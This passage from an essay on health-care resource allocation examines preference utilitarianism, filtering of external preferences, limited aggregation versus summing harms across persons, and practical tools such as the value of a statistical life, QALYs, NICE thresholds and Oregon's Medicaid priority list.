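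The sum includes Ana's preference once and each neighbour's once, so a utilitarian is arithmetically right to deny that this is double counting. But the neighbours' wishes still decide who gets the drug, even though the neighbours don't need it.

Harsanyi answers by excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when the people who hold them are fully informed. He bases all moral duties to others on "a general goodwill and human sympathy", and argues that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. If the neighbours hate Dan because of his religion, their preferences do not count. But Harsanyi's exclusion does not cover neighbours who are merely fond of Ana, and their support for her has the same effect on Dan. To protect him, a utilitarian would have to exclude all external preferences, including kind ones. The utilitarian could still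 count the grief of Ana's parents, but not their wish, for her sake, that she live.

Sen and Williams use an example to show that external preferences also cause problems for the Pareto principle. Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and cares even more that Ms B not read it. In Sen's original version, from 1970, Ms B would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy making A read it even more. If each decides whether to read it, B reads the book and A does not. Both would prefer that A read it and B not, so that outcome is better by the Pareto principle, even though neither would control their own reading.

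Excluding external preferences removes this conflict, since A personally wants not to read the book and B personally wants to read it. Harsanyi's theorem needs the Pareto principle, so he has a good reason to exclude them. But the principle then requires the authority to follow the preferences that remain after someone has decided which ones count, rather than what everyone actually prefers.

### Whether the filters need an independent standard

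Correcting false beliefs and faulty reasoning requires very little theory of the good. The authority can tell Ben the true risk of an operation without an opinion on how he should live. Harsanyi's condition that people be in the right state of mind requires more, because someone must decide whether calm, grief or religious fervour is most conducive to rational choice. Discounting adaptive preferences requires a view about which influences on people's wants are acceptable, and full information does not provide that view.

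Harsanyi excludes malicious preferences for a different reason. He argues that others have no duty to help a sadist satisfy a cruel wish, not that the sadist would gain nothing from it. This moral standard does not come from adding up preferences. Harsanyi praises the philosopher Leonard Nelson for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, but concedes that Nelson gave no clear criterion and that a satisfactory one would be "a major step forward".

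Other utilitarians have gone further. Sen and Williams cite the economist Peter Hammond, who revises "utility" to account for rights and accepts that the result may have little to do with individual preferences. They ask how far someone can redefine utility before the theory stops being utilitarian. If rights and fairness help determine the number that is supposed to settle the authority's choice, that number cannot also be a neutral way of deciding what rights and fairness require.

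A preference utilitarian could reject the moral filters and count every informed preference, including cruel ones. The theory would then be more consistent, but Dan would lose the drug because enough people hated him. Most defenders would rather accept some independent standard. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the constitutive claim and replies to recent objections from economists and philosophers of science.

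### Preferences as evidence

Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being, but that governments may still use preferences as evidence of it. Preferences are good evidence when people choose for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and are free from distorting influences. Ben's choice between two painkillers he has used for years meets these conditions. His vote to save Ana does not, because he was not choosing for his own benefit, and his resigned 0.95 may not, because a lack of treatment may have distorted it.

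This view explains why false beliefs matter without redefining what Ben "truly" prefers. A preference based on a false belief can be poor evidence of what is good for him, just as a broken fuel gauge is poor evidence of how much fuel is in the tank. The view also seems to let officials avoid disputes about what well-being is. Hersch explains in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* that policymakers who want to stay neutral between philosophical theories need a way to link preferences to well-being without adopting one of those theories, and Hausman offers one.

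We cannot check whether preferences are a reliable guide to well-being unless we have some idea of what well-being is. Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence available. People with very different theories of well-being agree that constant pain is bad, so officials can make some checks without deciding which theory is right. Checking is harder when preferences conflict with happiness or achievement, because the theories then disagree.

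On the evidential view, the 0.8 in the authority's calculation is an estimate. Random errors in such estimates would tend to cancel out across many patients. Adaptation, however, would lower the estimated value of a cure for every patient who had gone without treatment, so a larger sample would not correct the error.

### What people choose and what they expect to make them happier

Economists have compared preferences with one possible measure of well-being, the happiness that people expect from their options. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Each person considered some of 13 imaginary decisions, such as whether to take a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep or one paying $140,000 that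 allowed six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but the rate varied greatly between decisions, as these results from Cornell show. The results leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Chose the option they expected to be happier with | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
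|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving money | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Education or social life | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Interesting work or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

If the disagreements were careless errors, they should have gone in both directions about equally often. They did for the question about fruit, which the researchers had included as a check. In the more serious decisions, the disagreements mostly involved students giving up happiness for money, education or a career.

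The students also rated each option on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness predicted their choices far better than any other aspect, and alone it explained 38% of the variation in choice. Adding the others raised this to 41%. The most important of these was a sense of purpose, followed by control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. The other aspects added more for some major decisions, such as the choice between interesting work and a practical career, where they raised the figure from 24% to 37%.

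Whether these choices were mistakes depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist can say that students who gave up happiness for status chose badly. A preference theorist can answer that happiness was never all they wanted, and only 7% of the Cornell students said that any such choice of theirs had been a mistake. Hausman could add that a choice made for the family's happiness may be no evidence about the student's own good. In 28% of cases, the option respondents said they would want themselves to choose differed from the one they thought they would choose. This fits Sen's suspicion that one ranking cannot represent everything a person cares about.

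The choices were hypothetical, but a later study used real ones. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to train. A national system uses these rankings to assign places, and its design gives students good reason to rank honestly. The researchers compared every pair among each student's top four programmes. In 52% of pairs, students expected to be happier during training at the programme they had ranked higher; in 27% they expected to be equally happy, and in 21% less happy. When they rated programmes on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, the programme they had ranked higher was rated higher in 65% of pairs, equal in 18% and lower in 17%. Prestige and a partner's wishes counted for more in the students'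 choices than in their expected happiness. Because the students answered after choosing, they may have exaggerated how happy their favourites would make them, so the true agreement could be lower.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) found in *Would you choose to be happy?* that people also trade happiness against income, health, family, career success and education. An earlier version of the paper reports a sample of nearly 13,000 people. According to LSE's summary of the study, happiness mattered much more to respondents than being rich, successful or educated, but about as much as health.

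*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 126 aspects of life. Respondents rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as four more points of one aspect or five of another. The first version used over a million choices by 3,358 people. An extra point of life satisfaction was worth about twice as much as a point of the average aspect, while many aspects of family life, health and financial security were worth five to 20 times as much. The health of the respondent's children was worth the most, at 67 times the average. In a revised version, with 896 people and over half a million choices, family, money and health again ranked above happiness and life satisfaction. Some respondents may have answered as they thought they should, but in the first version the social desirability of an aspect explained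 only 15% of the variation in its value.

The top result is a problem for inferring a person's welfare from their preferences. Parents would give up much of their own satisfaction for their children's health, but their choices do not show how much of the value they place on that health is a benefit to themselves.

The survey also gives some evidence about adaptation. Respondents who had less of an aspect tended to want more of it, especially when it was hard to obtain, such as health. If people usually adapted by wanting less of what they lacked, we would expect the opposite. But the respondents were American internet users rather than people in extreme poverty, and they rated their own levels. Someone who had stopped noticing their poor health might rate it as good, and the survey would not detect the adaptation.

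## The case against adding benefits across persons

An authority could agree that Ben's preferences show exactly how much good a cure would do him, and still refuse to add that good to other people's. Rawls gave the best-known reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But if the authority pays for the cures, Ana loses and other people benefit. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

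A utilitarian can reply that if the authority saves Ana, Ben gets no compensation either. Someone loses whatever the authority does, so critics of adding benefits need another way to choose. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described one that compares claims in pairs. The authority compares Ana's claim with Ben's, then with the next patient's, and so on. Hers is stronger each time, so if only these comparisons matter, the authority should save her however many patients are in pain. Nagel thought a plausible morality would include both this method and addition.

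### Whether five lives count for more than one

Comparing claims in pairs gives no answer when everyone has the same amount at stake. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, as Diamond would between two patients, to give all six an even chance of survival.

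Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person or five others. He argued that if the one person owned the drug, that person could use it without wronging the five, and that an outsider could therefore make the same choice on that person's behalf. He would rescue five objects from a fire rather than one if all six were equally valuable, but he did not reason this way about people. He thought a death matters because of what the person who dies loses, and when five people die, each loses only one life.

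Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that permission to favour oneself does not extend to outsiders. Perhaps Ben may spend his savings on saving his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but an official who saved one stranger's arm and let another stranger die would be acting wrongly. Parfit also denied that saving five people rather than one treats the one as less important: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

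This is a good reply to the coin toss, but it does not show that harms of different sizes can be added together. Someone can favour the five without calculating a total, by balancing one of them against the single person and letting the other four break the tie. Henning (2023) notes that some critics of aggregation nevertheless deny that we ought to save the greater number.

A posthumously published essay by Taurek gives a different reason for doubting the sum. Two people have a combined weight but no combined sprinting ability to compare with Usain Bolt's. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* extends the point to curiosity, which depends on a person's point of view in complex ways. How much something matters to a person also depends on their point of view, so perhaps it does not add up across people either. The analogy is suggestive, but utilitarians who rely on Harsanyi's theorem do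 not need to find a combined quantity in the world, so a critic still has to say which of the theorem's conditions is false.

### Counting only relevant claims

Few critics of adding benefits across persons want to ignore numbers altogether. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

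In a passage quoted in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Scanlon suggests that numbers matter when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. This position is usually called limited aggregation. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities is similar. If we can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat, she thinks the sore throat should not break the tie.

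Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, states it for choices about health:

1. Everyone whose health-related well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. People's claims compete if and only if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
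3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

To decide whether a weaker claim is "strong enough", Voorhoeve imagines being the person who has it and caring about oneself as much as morality allows. The claim is relevant if that person could permissibly put it before the stronger one. Someone facing paraplegia may use their own resources to prevent it rather than to save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is not relevant to death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

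By this test, Ben's lifelong pain is probably relevant to Ana's death. Curing him is worth 0.2 and saving her is worth 1, but he starts out much better off than she does. Suppose this makes his claim a tenth as strong as hers, and that preventing a mild headache is worth a millionth of saving her life. These assumptions give the following results.

| Ana's life or… | Simple sum of preferences | Voorhoeve's rule |
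|---|---|---|
| 5 cures for lasting pain | Equal | Save Ana |
| 10 cures for lasting pain | Pay for the cures | Equal |
| 11 cures for lasting pain | Pay for the cures | Pay for the cures |
| 1 million mild headaches | Equal | Save Ana |
| 1 billion mild headaches | Prevent the headaches | Save Ana |

The rule still adds up the claims of patients like Ben, so it needs a common scale for different people, just as the utilitarian sum does. It also creates a sudden drop in the weight of those claims. If Ben's pain were slightly milder, so that he could no longer justify putting his own relief before a stranger's life, even a billion patients like him would not outweigh Ana.

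The rule matches many people's judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that some number of paraplegias could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought that neither could, and 4% gave the utilitarian answer that both could. The sample probably overrepresented people interested in the question.

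Hausman objects that public health systems routinely treat minor ailments with money that could prevent deaths. Voorhoeve replies that a cold occasionally turns into a dangerous lung infection, and that taxpayers may contribute more to a system that also treats their minor complaints. He thinks the public outcry in Oregon, where the two kinds of treatment did compete for a fixed budget, supports his rule.

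### Options that matter even if nobody takes them

Critics including Alastair Norcross and Parfit object that the rule lets an option affect the decision even when nobody will choose it. Suppose the authority can either save Ana, prevent 1,000 paraplegias or prevent a billion people from each losing a finger. Under the rule, a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, and the billion fingers outweigh the 1,000 paraplegias. If the authority can save Ana, the fingers do not count, so it should prevent the paraplegias. If it cannot save her, it should prevent the lost fingers. The authority therefore has to find out whether it can save Ana, even though it will not save her in either case.

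Voorhoeve answers with a case about a promise. You would rather live alone than take in an asylum seeker, and you have no duty to take one in. Then a friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may not refuse him merely to keep your privacy, but you may refuse him to house the asylum seeker. So you take in the asylum seeker because your friend asked to stay, even though you turn him down. If you could not remember whether he had asked, you would have to find out before you could decide.

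The example shows that a reasonable person can choose this way, but it gives less support to the claim that the authority owes Ana this kind of respect. The promise explains why the friend would have a complaint if you stayed alone. Ana dies whether the authority prevents the paraplegias or the lost fingers, so a utilitarian will ask why she should care which it prevents.

### Adding people to the groups

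Tomlin thinks limited aggregationists have answered the objection about unchosen options. He objects instead that their rule is ambiguous when the people in a group have claims of different strengths. He assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but that a mild impairment is not relevant to a death.

On one reading, we decide whether a claim counts by comparing it with the strongest claim in the opposing group. Suppose Ana faces death, and ten people on the other side face severe impairment and only just outweigh her. Now add one person facing mild impairment to Ana's side and a billion such people to the other. The one person's claim counts because the strongest claim against it is to avoid severe impairment, but the billion claims don't count because they are compared with Ana's claim to avoid death. The single extra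 claim can therefore tip the decision in Ana's favor.

On another reading, we compare every claim with the strongest claim in either group and ignore those that are much weaker. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment rather than ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. The mild impairments no longer count, because they are too minor compared with death, and the ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew must turn round and save the ten. This reading therefore implies that adding a dying person to a group can make the group less worth saving.

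Mann defends the first reading against Tomlin in *The relevance view*, and Mann (2026) develops the position further in a doctoral thesis. Tomlin accepted limited aggregation until he found these cases.

He also doubts that the rule applies to most health budgets. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, enough for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could treat any two of these patients together, so by the second clause of the rule no two claims compete. The rule could instead count claims as competing whenever the budget cannot cover all of them. But if saving Ana were cheap, her claim would then rule out cheap treatments for many people with mild impairments, and the rest of the money would go to expensive treatments for a few people with severe ones. The hospital would be ignoring the larger group out of respect for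 Ana's claim, even though it was already saving her.

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* extends Tomlin's argument into a dilemma for every limited aggregation view. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) explains the dilemma with four levels of harm: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims at one level equal one claim at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels higher.

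- One death against five lost limbs: prevent the lost limbs, since four would equal the death.
- A hundred paraplegias against 1,000 lost fingers: prevent the lost fingers, since 400 would equal the paraplegias.

Now suppose two hospital wards merge, so that we can save either the dying person and the 100 facing paraplegia, or the five facing lost limbs and the 1,000 facing lost fingers. It seems we should still choose the second group, because it combines the groups we should save in the two earlier choices. But if we compare the dying person with the 1,000 and the 100 with the five, the first group is favored, because preventing one death takes priority over preventing any number of lost fingers, and preventing 100 cases of paraplegia takes priority over preventing five lost limbs. No limited aggregation view can be consistent with both pairings.

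Hart accepts this result and compares it to picking a football team, where choosing the better player for each position may not produce the better team. He thinks we should match claims with the relevant claims closest to them in strength. In the merged wards, the paraplegias balance the lost limbs, which leaves nothing relevant to outweigh the death, so we should save the first group. This also avoids the other half of Horton's dilemma, in which adding more and stronger claims to the winning side makes it lose.

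Hart's method provides a better explanation to the paraplegic patients than the alternative, because it compares them with people who have almost as much at stake. But it makes the result depend on how an authority divides its decisions. Even if two wards each decide correctly, their combined choices may be ones their hospital should reject. Hart replies that choices should be judged together when making one restricts the other. This is plausible, but in a health service with a single budget, almost every choice restricts some other.

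Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, avoid these problems with a fixed threshold. Claims above it concern what people need for basic activities, such as forming relationships, learning and playing. Death, paralysis, a lost finger and a very bad case of flu are above the threshold, while liver spots and hangovers are below it. Claims above the threshold always count against each other, and claims below it never count against them. A claim's status does not depend on which other claims are present, so adding another group cannot change it.

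The drawback is that enough cases of bad flu would outweigh Ana's life, which many people who favour limited aggregation wanted to avoid. Liao and Lim also prefer a version on which we may satisfy either side if all the claims are below the threshold. We would then be permitted to cure one hangover rather than a billion.

### Small risks of death

Almost everyone accepts tiny risks of death for small benefits, for example when they drive to a pharmacy to buy aspirin. If we keep taking such risks, someone will probably die. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that it is inconsistent to allow these risks but insist on saving a life rather than curing any number of headaches.

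Suppose a billion people have headaches, and giving them all a pill would cure them but kill one of them at random. Each would gladly accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to be cured, so by the Pareto principle for lotteries it is better to give them the pill, even though one person will certainly die. Someone who forbids trading one life for the others' headache relief therefore has to reject this principle, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes.

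A limited aggregationist could instead allow the pill by discounting each claim by its probability, so that a tiny risk of death gives someone only a very weak claim. But suppose the authority can either save Ana from certain death or vaccinate five million people, each of whom otherwise has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On this view, the authority should save Ana because each claim to the vaccine is too weak to be relevant to a certain death, even though the vaccine would save five people on average. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, also rejects the most popular ways of extending limited aggregation to risk, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few.

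In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses cases about risk to argue that no adequate theory of limited aggregation is possible. In one case, which Wu retells in *Aggregation and Reductio*, you walk down a corridor with an enormous number of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery. At the end, one ticket is drawn and its holder dies. Pressing any one button seems fine because the risk is so small, but pressing them all cures the headaches and makes it certain that someone dies. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar raises the same problem for people who think we may go on running such risks even though some of them will eventually lead to deaths.

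Wu shows that the problem does not depend on risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. You know in advance that you will face three choices, each involving different people.

| Day | What the view tells you to save | What you give up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
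| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers |

By following the view each day, you save exactly half as many lives, arms and fingers as you could have.

Wu responds that a series of choices can be impermissible as a whole even if each choice is permissible. Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, even if one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea with a dollar. You end up with the same drinks and two dollars less than you could have had. Likewise, morality may require you to bear one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, without requiring you to bear decades of pain through a long series of such choices.

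These examples show that views other than limited aggregation also have this problem, but they do not make the result on Wednesday any more acceptable. Someone who knows on Monday about all three choices should judge the plan as a whole, and must then depart from limited aggregation on at least one day. A health authority that makes many such decisions every year is in the same position.

### From one death to very many headaches

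Norcross (1998) also argues, in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, that enough headaches are worse than a death. The argument relies on two comparisons. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since five of them would die on average. And it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches.

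A more gradual version, which Norcross and Larry Temkin have both discussed, does not need risk:

1. For any harm more serious than a mild headache, a slightly milder harm to a much larger number of people is worse.
2. A series of such steps leads from one death, through paralysis, lost limbs and broken bones, to mild headaches.
3. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
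4. Therefore, some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

If the number of people grew a thousandfold at each of ten steps, the last group would contain 10³⁰ people. The sequence is a problem for limited aggregation because supporters of that view accept many of the individual steps, such as the claim that enough paraplegias are worse than a death.

In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The gradual version needs more than an endless supply of slightly milder harms, because if each step covered only half the remaining distance to a broken finger, the series would never reach a headache. But a series of a few familiar injuries does seem to reach one, so a critic should be able to say which comparison fails.

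Temkin takes seriously the possibility that the third premise is false and "worse than" is not transitive. This would depart from utilitarianism much more than changing the weights would, because numbers can represent a ranking only if it is transitive. Tomlin points out that it is less strange for "ought to be chosen over" to be intransitive. Suppose you can give a gift to one of three people. Everyone else's happiness slightly favours Alice over Beth and Beth over Carol, but Carol would be miserable if she lost to Alice specifically. Even a utilitarian may then choose Alice over Beth, Beth over Carol, and Carol over Alice.

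Incommensurability offers a way to keep transitivity. Suppose that at one step, perhaps from a lost finger to a broken one, the outcomes are on a par. The larger group's harm is then not worse, and the chain breaks. This is easier to believe than that the larger group's harm is less bad. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the parity has to be persistent: it must hold however large the larger group becomes. If a billion broken fingers were on a par with a lost finger but a trillion were worse, the step would still work with a trillion.

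Chang suggests that parity may persist in a series like this one, although in her chaining argument enough small changes end it. Breaking the chain also doesn't show that Ana's death is worse than the headaches. If the two are on a par, the authority may let her die to prevent the headaches.

Another response is to separate which outcome is worse from what we ought to do. Liao and Lim take no position on whether a death is worse than billions of liver spots, and say only that we should prevent the death. Someone could accept the conclusion of the sequence argument and still hold that the authority owes it to Ana to save her. This view abandons the utilitarian principle that we should bring about the best outcome, but it is consistent.

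*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* argues that this middle ground is unstable. In its example, a performance starts a few minutes late for more people than there are atoms in the observable universe, only because a stage manager was careless. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, and we should not trust them when they favor saving a life over preventing the delay. If it hardly matters, then the interests of different people seem not to add up even when nothing more serious competes with them. A limited aggregationist could answer that the delay's importance depends on the alternatives, but it seems possible to judge how bad a delay is without knowing them.

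The dilemma is hardest for people who rely on intuitions about headaches. Those who start from Voorhoeve's test of what a person may permissibly put before a stranger's life have a separate reason for their view, and can accept that the delay is very bad. In *Partial Aggregation*, the announcement of a workshop in Manchester, Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé (2025) list as an open question whether the position is consistent or collapses into one of the extremes.

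## The case for numbers as a practical tool of government

The health authority has to spend its budget this year, without waiting for philosophers to agree on whether headaches add up to a death. Many economists and officials defend a common measure for this reason alone, without claiming that any number expresses what Ana's life is really worth. They argue that every government already trades lives against other things, and that it does so more consistently and openly if it publishes the rate.

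Suppose a transport department refuses to spend $5 million on a crash barrier that would prevent one death, while an environment department spends $50 million to prevent one death from a chemical in drinking water. If other roads need the same barrier, the $50 million could have saved ten people instead of one. Nobody may notice this mismatch while each department relies on its own judgement. Requiring both to use the same published figure makes it obvious, and people who think the figure is too low can argue for a higher one.

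Someone who thinks that life and money have no common measure can accept most of this argument, because it compares lives only with other lives. To save as many people as possible with a given sum, the departments need the same limit on what they will spend per death prevented, but that limit does not have to reflect the true value of a life. The government has to compare money with lives only when it decides how high to set the limit, and so how much money to put into safety rather than schools or lower taxes.

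### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year from polluted air, and each would pay up to $1,200 to remove it. On average, the pollution would kill one of them. Together they would pay up to $12 million (10,000 × $1,200) to prevent that one expected death, and economists call this total the value of a statistical life. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows who would die, or whether anyone would. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that the pollution would kill none of them.

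Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) write in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the figure is "emphatically not the value of a human life". Nobody in the group has offered to die for $12 million, and few of them could pay that much to avoid certain death. The figure is an exchange rate between money and small risks, and it does not apply to large ones. The authority cannot use it to determine what survival is worth to Ana, who would presumably give up everything she owns to live.

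Economists often estimate the figure from wages. If window cleaners on tall buildings earn $1,200 a year more than those at ground level, and their yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 higher, the extra pay implies a value of $12 million. Jobs also differ in skill, location and the risk of injury, so researchers have to isolate the effect of fatal risk on pay. They also have to assume that workers know the risks and could have taken a safer job. Someone with no other offer may accept a dangerous job for little extra pay without caring any less about staying alive. Spending on safer cars and bicycle helmets provides similar evidence.

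The other method is to survey people about what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Surveys can include retired people and cover risks that have no market, such as pollution. But respondents are not spending real money, and their answers may hardly change when the size of the risk does. Hubbell and Krupnick cite a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared 277 studies from 49 countries.

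The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department updates the figure each year for inflation and real income growth. At this value, a road improvement that should prevent two deaths is worth building if it costs less than $28.4 million, even if it has no other benefits. The White House's guidance to agencies gives a range with an upper end of about $16 million in 2023 dollars.

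### Quality-adjusted life years

Counting deaths prevented doesn't help the authority value Ben's cure, because the cure prevents none. The authority could ask what he would pay for it, but health services that treat people regardless of their means usually prefer to measure benefits in units of health rather than money. The most common unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poor health usually falls in between.

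The two main ways to put a number on poor health are the standard gamble, which put Ben's life in pain at 0.8, and the time trade-off, which put it at 0.64. Health agencies usually ask the public to imagine the condition instead of asking patients. This avoids giving a low value to treatment for patients who have resigned themselves to their illness, but it also means the number used does not come from Ben.

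Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten years ahead of them, saving Ana costs £400,000, and each cure costs £80,000. For the same money, the authority can then either save Ana or pay for five cures. The table leaves out the somewhat lower weight that agencies usually give to later years.

| | A year in pain counts as 0.8 | A year in pain counts as 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs from saving Ana | 10 | 10 |
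| Cost per QALY | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| QALYs from five cures | 10 | 18 |
| Cost per QALY | £40,000 | About £22,200 |

NICE, the body that decides which new medicines the National Health Service in England should pay for, now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. If a year in pain counts as 0.8, neither Ana's treatment nor the cures meet the threshold. If it counts as 0.64, the cures meet the threshold easily, but Ana's treatment still does not. Whether Ben gets his cure would therefore depend on which of two respectable survey methods is used.

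NICE's committees consider other factors besides the threshold, and they can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of very rare diseases. If Ana's illness were rare enough, NICE could approve the same £400,000 treatment.

The threshold is supposed to reflect what the health service gives up elsewhere. If hospitals can produce a QALY for £15,000 by hiring more nurses, funding a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. But the old range of £20,000 to £30,000 was not based on evidence about such losses, and the government raised it for other reasons. NICE states that the new thresholds, which its committees apply from April 2026, "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy". It expects them to allow three to five more medicines a year. This fits the view that the number is a convention. Because the threshold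 is public, critics can point out that other patients may be worse off as a result of the change.

### Oregon's first list

Oregon's first attempt to rank medical services shows what can go wrong. Hadorn's *Oregon Priority-Setting Process* describes the textbook rule, which is to divide the cost of each service by its expected health benefit. A state that funds the services with the lowest ratios first, until its money runs out, should get the most health for its budget.

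In the 1990 list, capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the mother. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed the state's figures in 1991. A tooth cap cost about $38 and improved a patient's quality of life by 0.08 for four years, a total of 0.32 QALYs. The surgery cost $4,015 and brought a benefit of 0.71 for 48 years, or about 34 QALYs. Both cost slightly under $120 per QALY, but the tooth cap ranked higher because it was marginally cheaper per QALY on the state's unrounded figures. Some dental work also ranked above surgery for appendicitis.

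On the state's own figures, the surgery did about 100 times as much good as a tooth cap but also cost about 100 times as much, so the ranking did not mean that a tooth mattered more than a woman's life. The method did imply that 105 tooth caps, which cost about the same as one operation, are roughly as good as saving her. Voorhoeve's rule of counting only relevant claims would forbid that trade, because nobody may let a stranger die to have their own tooth capped.

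Poor data also contributed. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. For the 1990 list, they found a rank correlation of −0.08, which means practically no relationship. The public outcry was not a fair judgment of cost-effectiveness, since the list did not measure it well. But better data would not have removed the problem with the tooth caps, because enough cheap, minor treatments can always match an expensive one that saves a life.

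The state's commissioners then sorted services into broad categories, ranked the categories using public opinion and their own judgement, and used cost mainly to break ties. Tengs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between one of the later lists and published cost-effectiveness, so the commissioners came closer to the published figures after they stopped ranking services by their ratios. Defenders of open numbers can add that the first list was easy to correct because everyone could see what was wrong with it.

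### Disability and age

In August 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's revised plan. HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), which reproduces the health department's papers, gives the main reason: the plan would have discriminated against disabled people, in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Oregon changed its method again and got approval the following year.

QALYs raise the same problem. If Ana will live with a disability that makes each year count as 0.7, saving her for ten years produces seven QALYs instead of ten. Four cures worth two QALYs each would then outweigh her life, but it would take six if she were going to live in full health. She may want to live just as much in either case. A 2010 US law forbids Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, from using a threshold of this kind to decide what it covers.

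One response is to count every year of added life as 1, whatever the patient's health. This protects Ana, but it makes the arithmetic inconsistent. Saving her with the disability would count as 10, and curing the disability afterwards would add 3, for a total of 13. Saving her directly into full health would count as only 10, although she ends up with the same life. An authority can accept this inconsistency to treat patients equally, but it is then no longer maximising a single quantity.

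The value of a statistical life is normally the same for everyone, while QALYs favour people with more years ahead of them. Susan Dudley, a scholar of regulation, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* that society will pay more to extend an eight-year-old's life to 81 than to extend an 80-year-old's to the same age. The child's benefit is 73 times as large if we count years and the same if we count deaths, but neither calculation includes how much the extra year matters to the 80-year-old.

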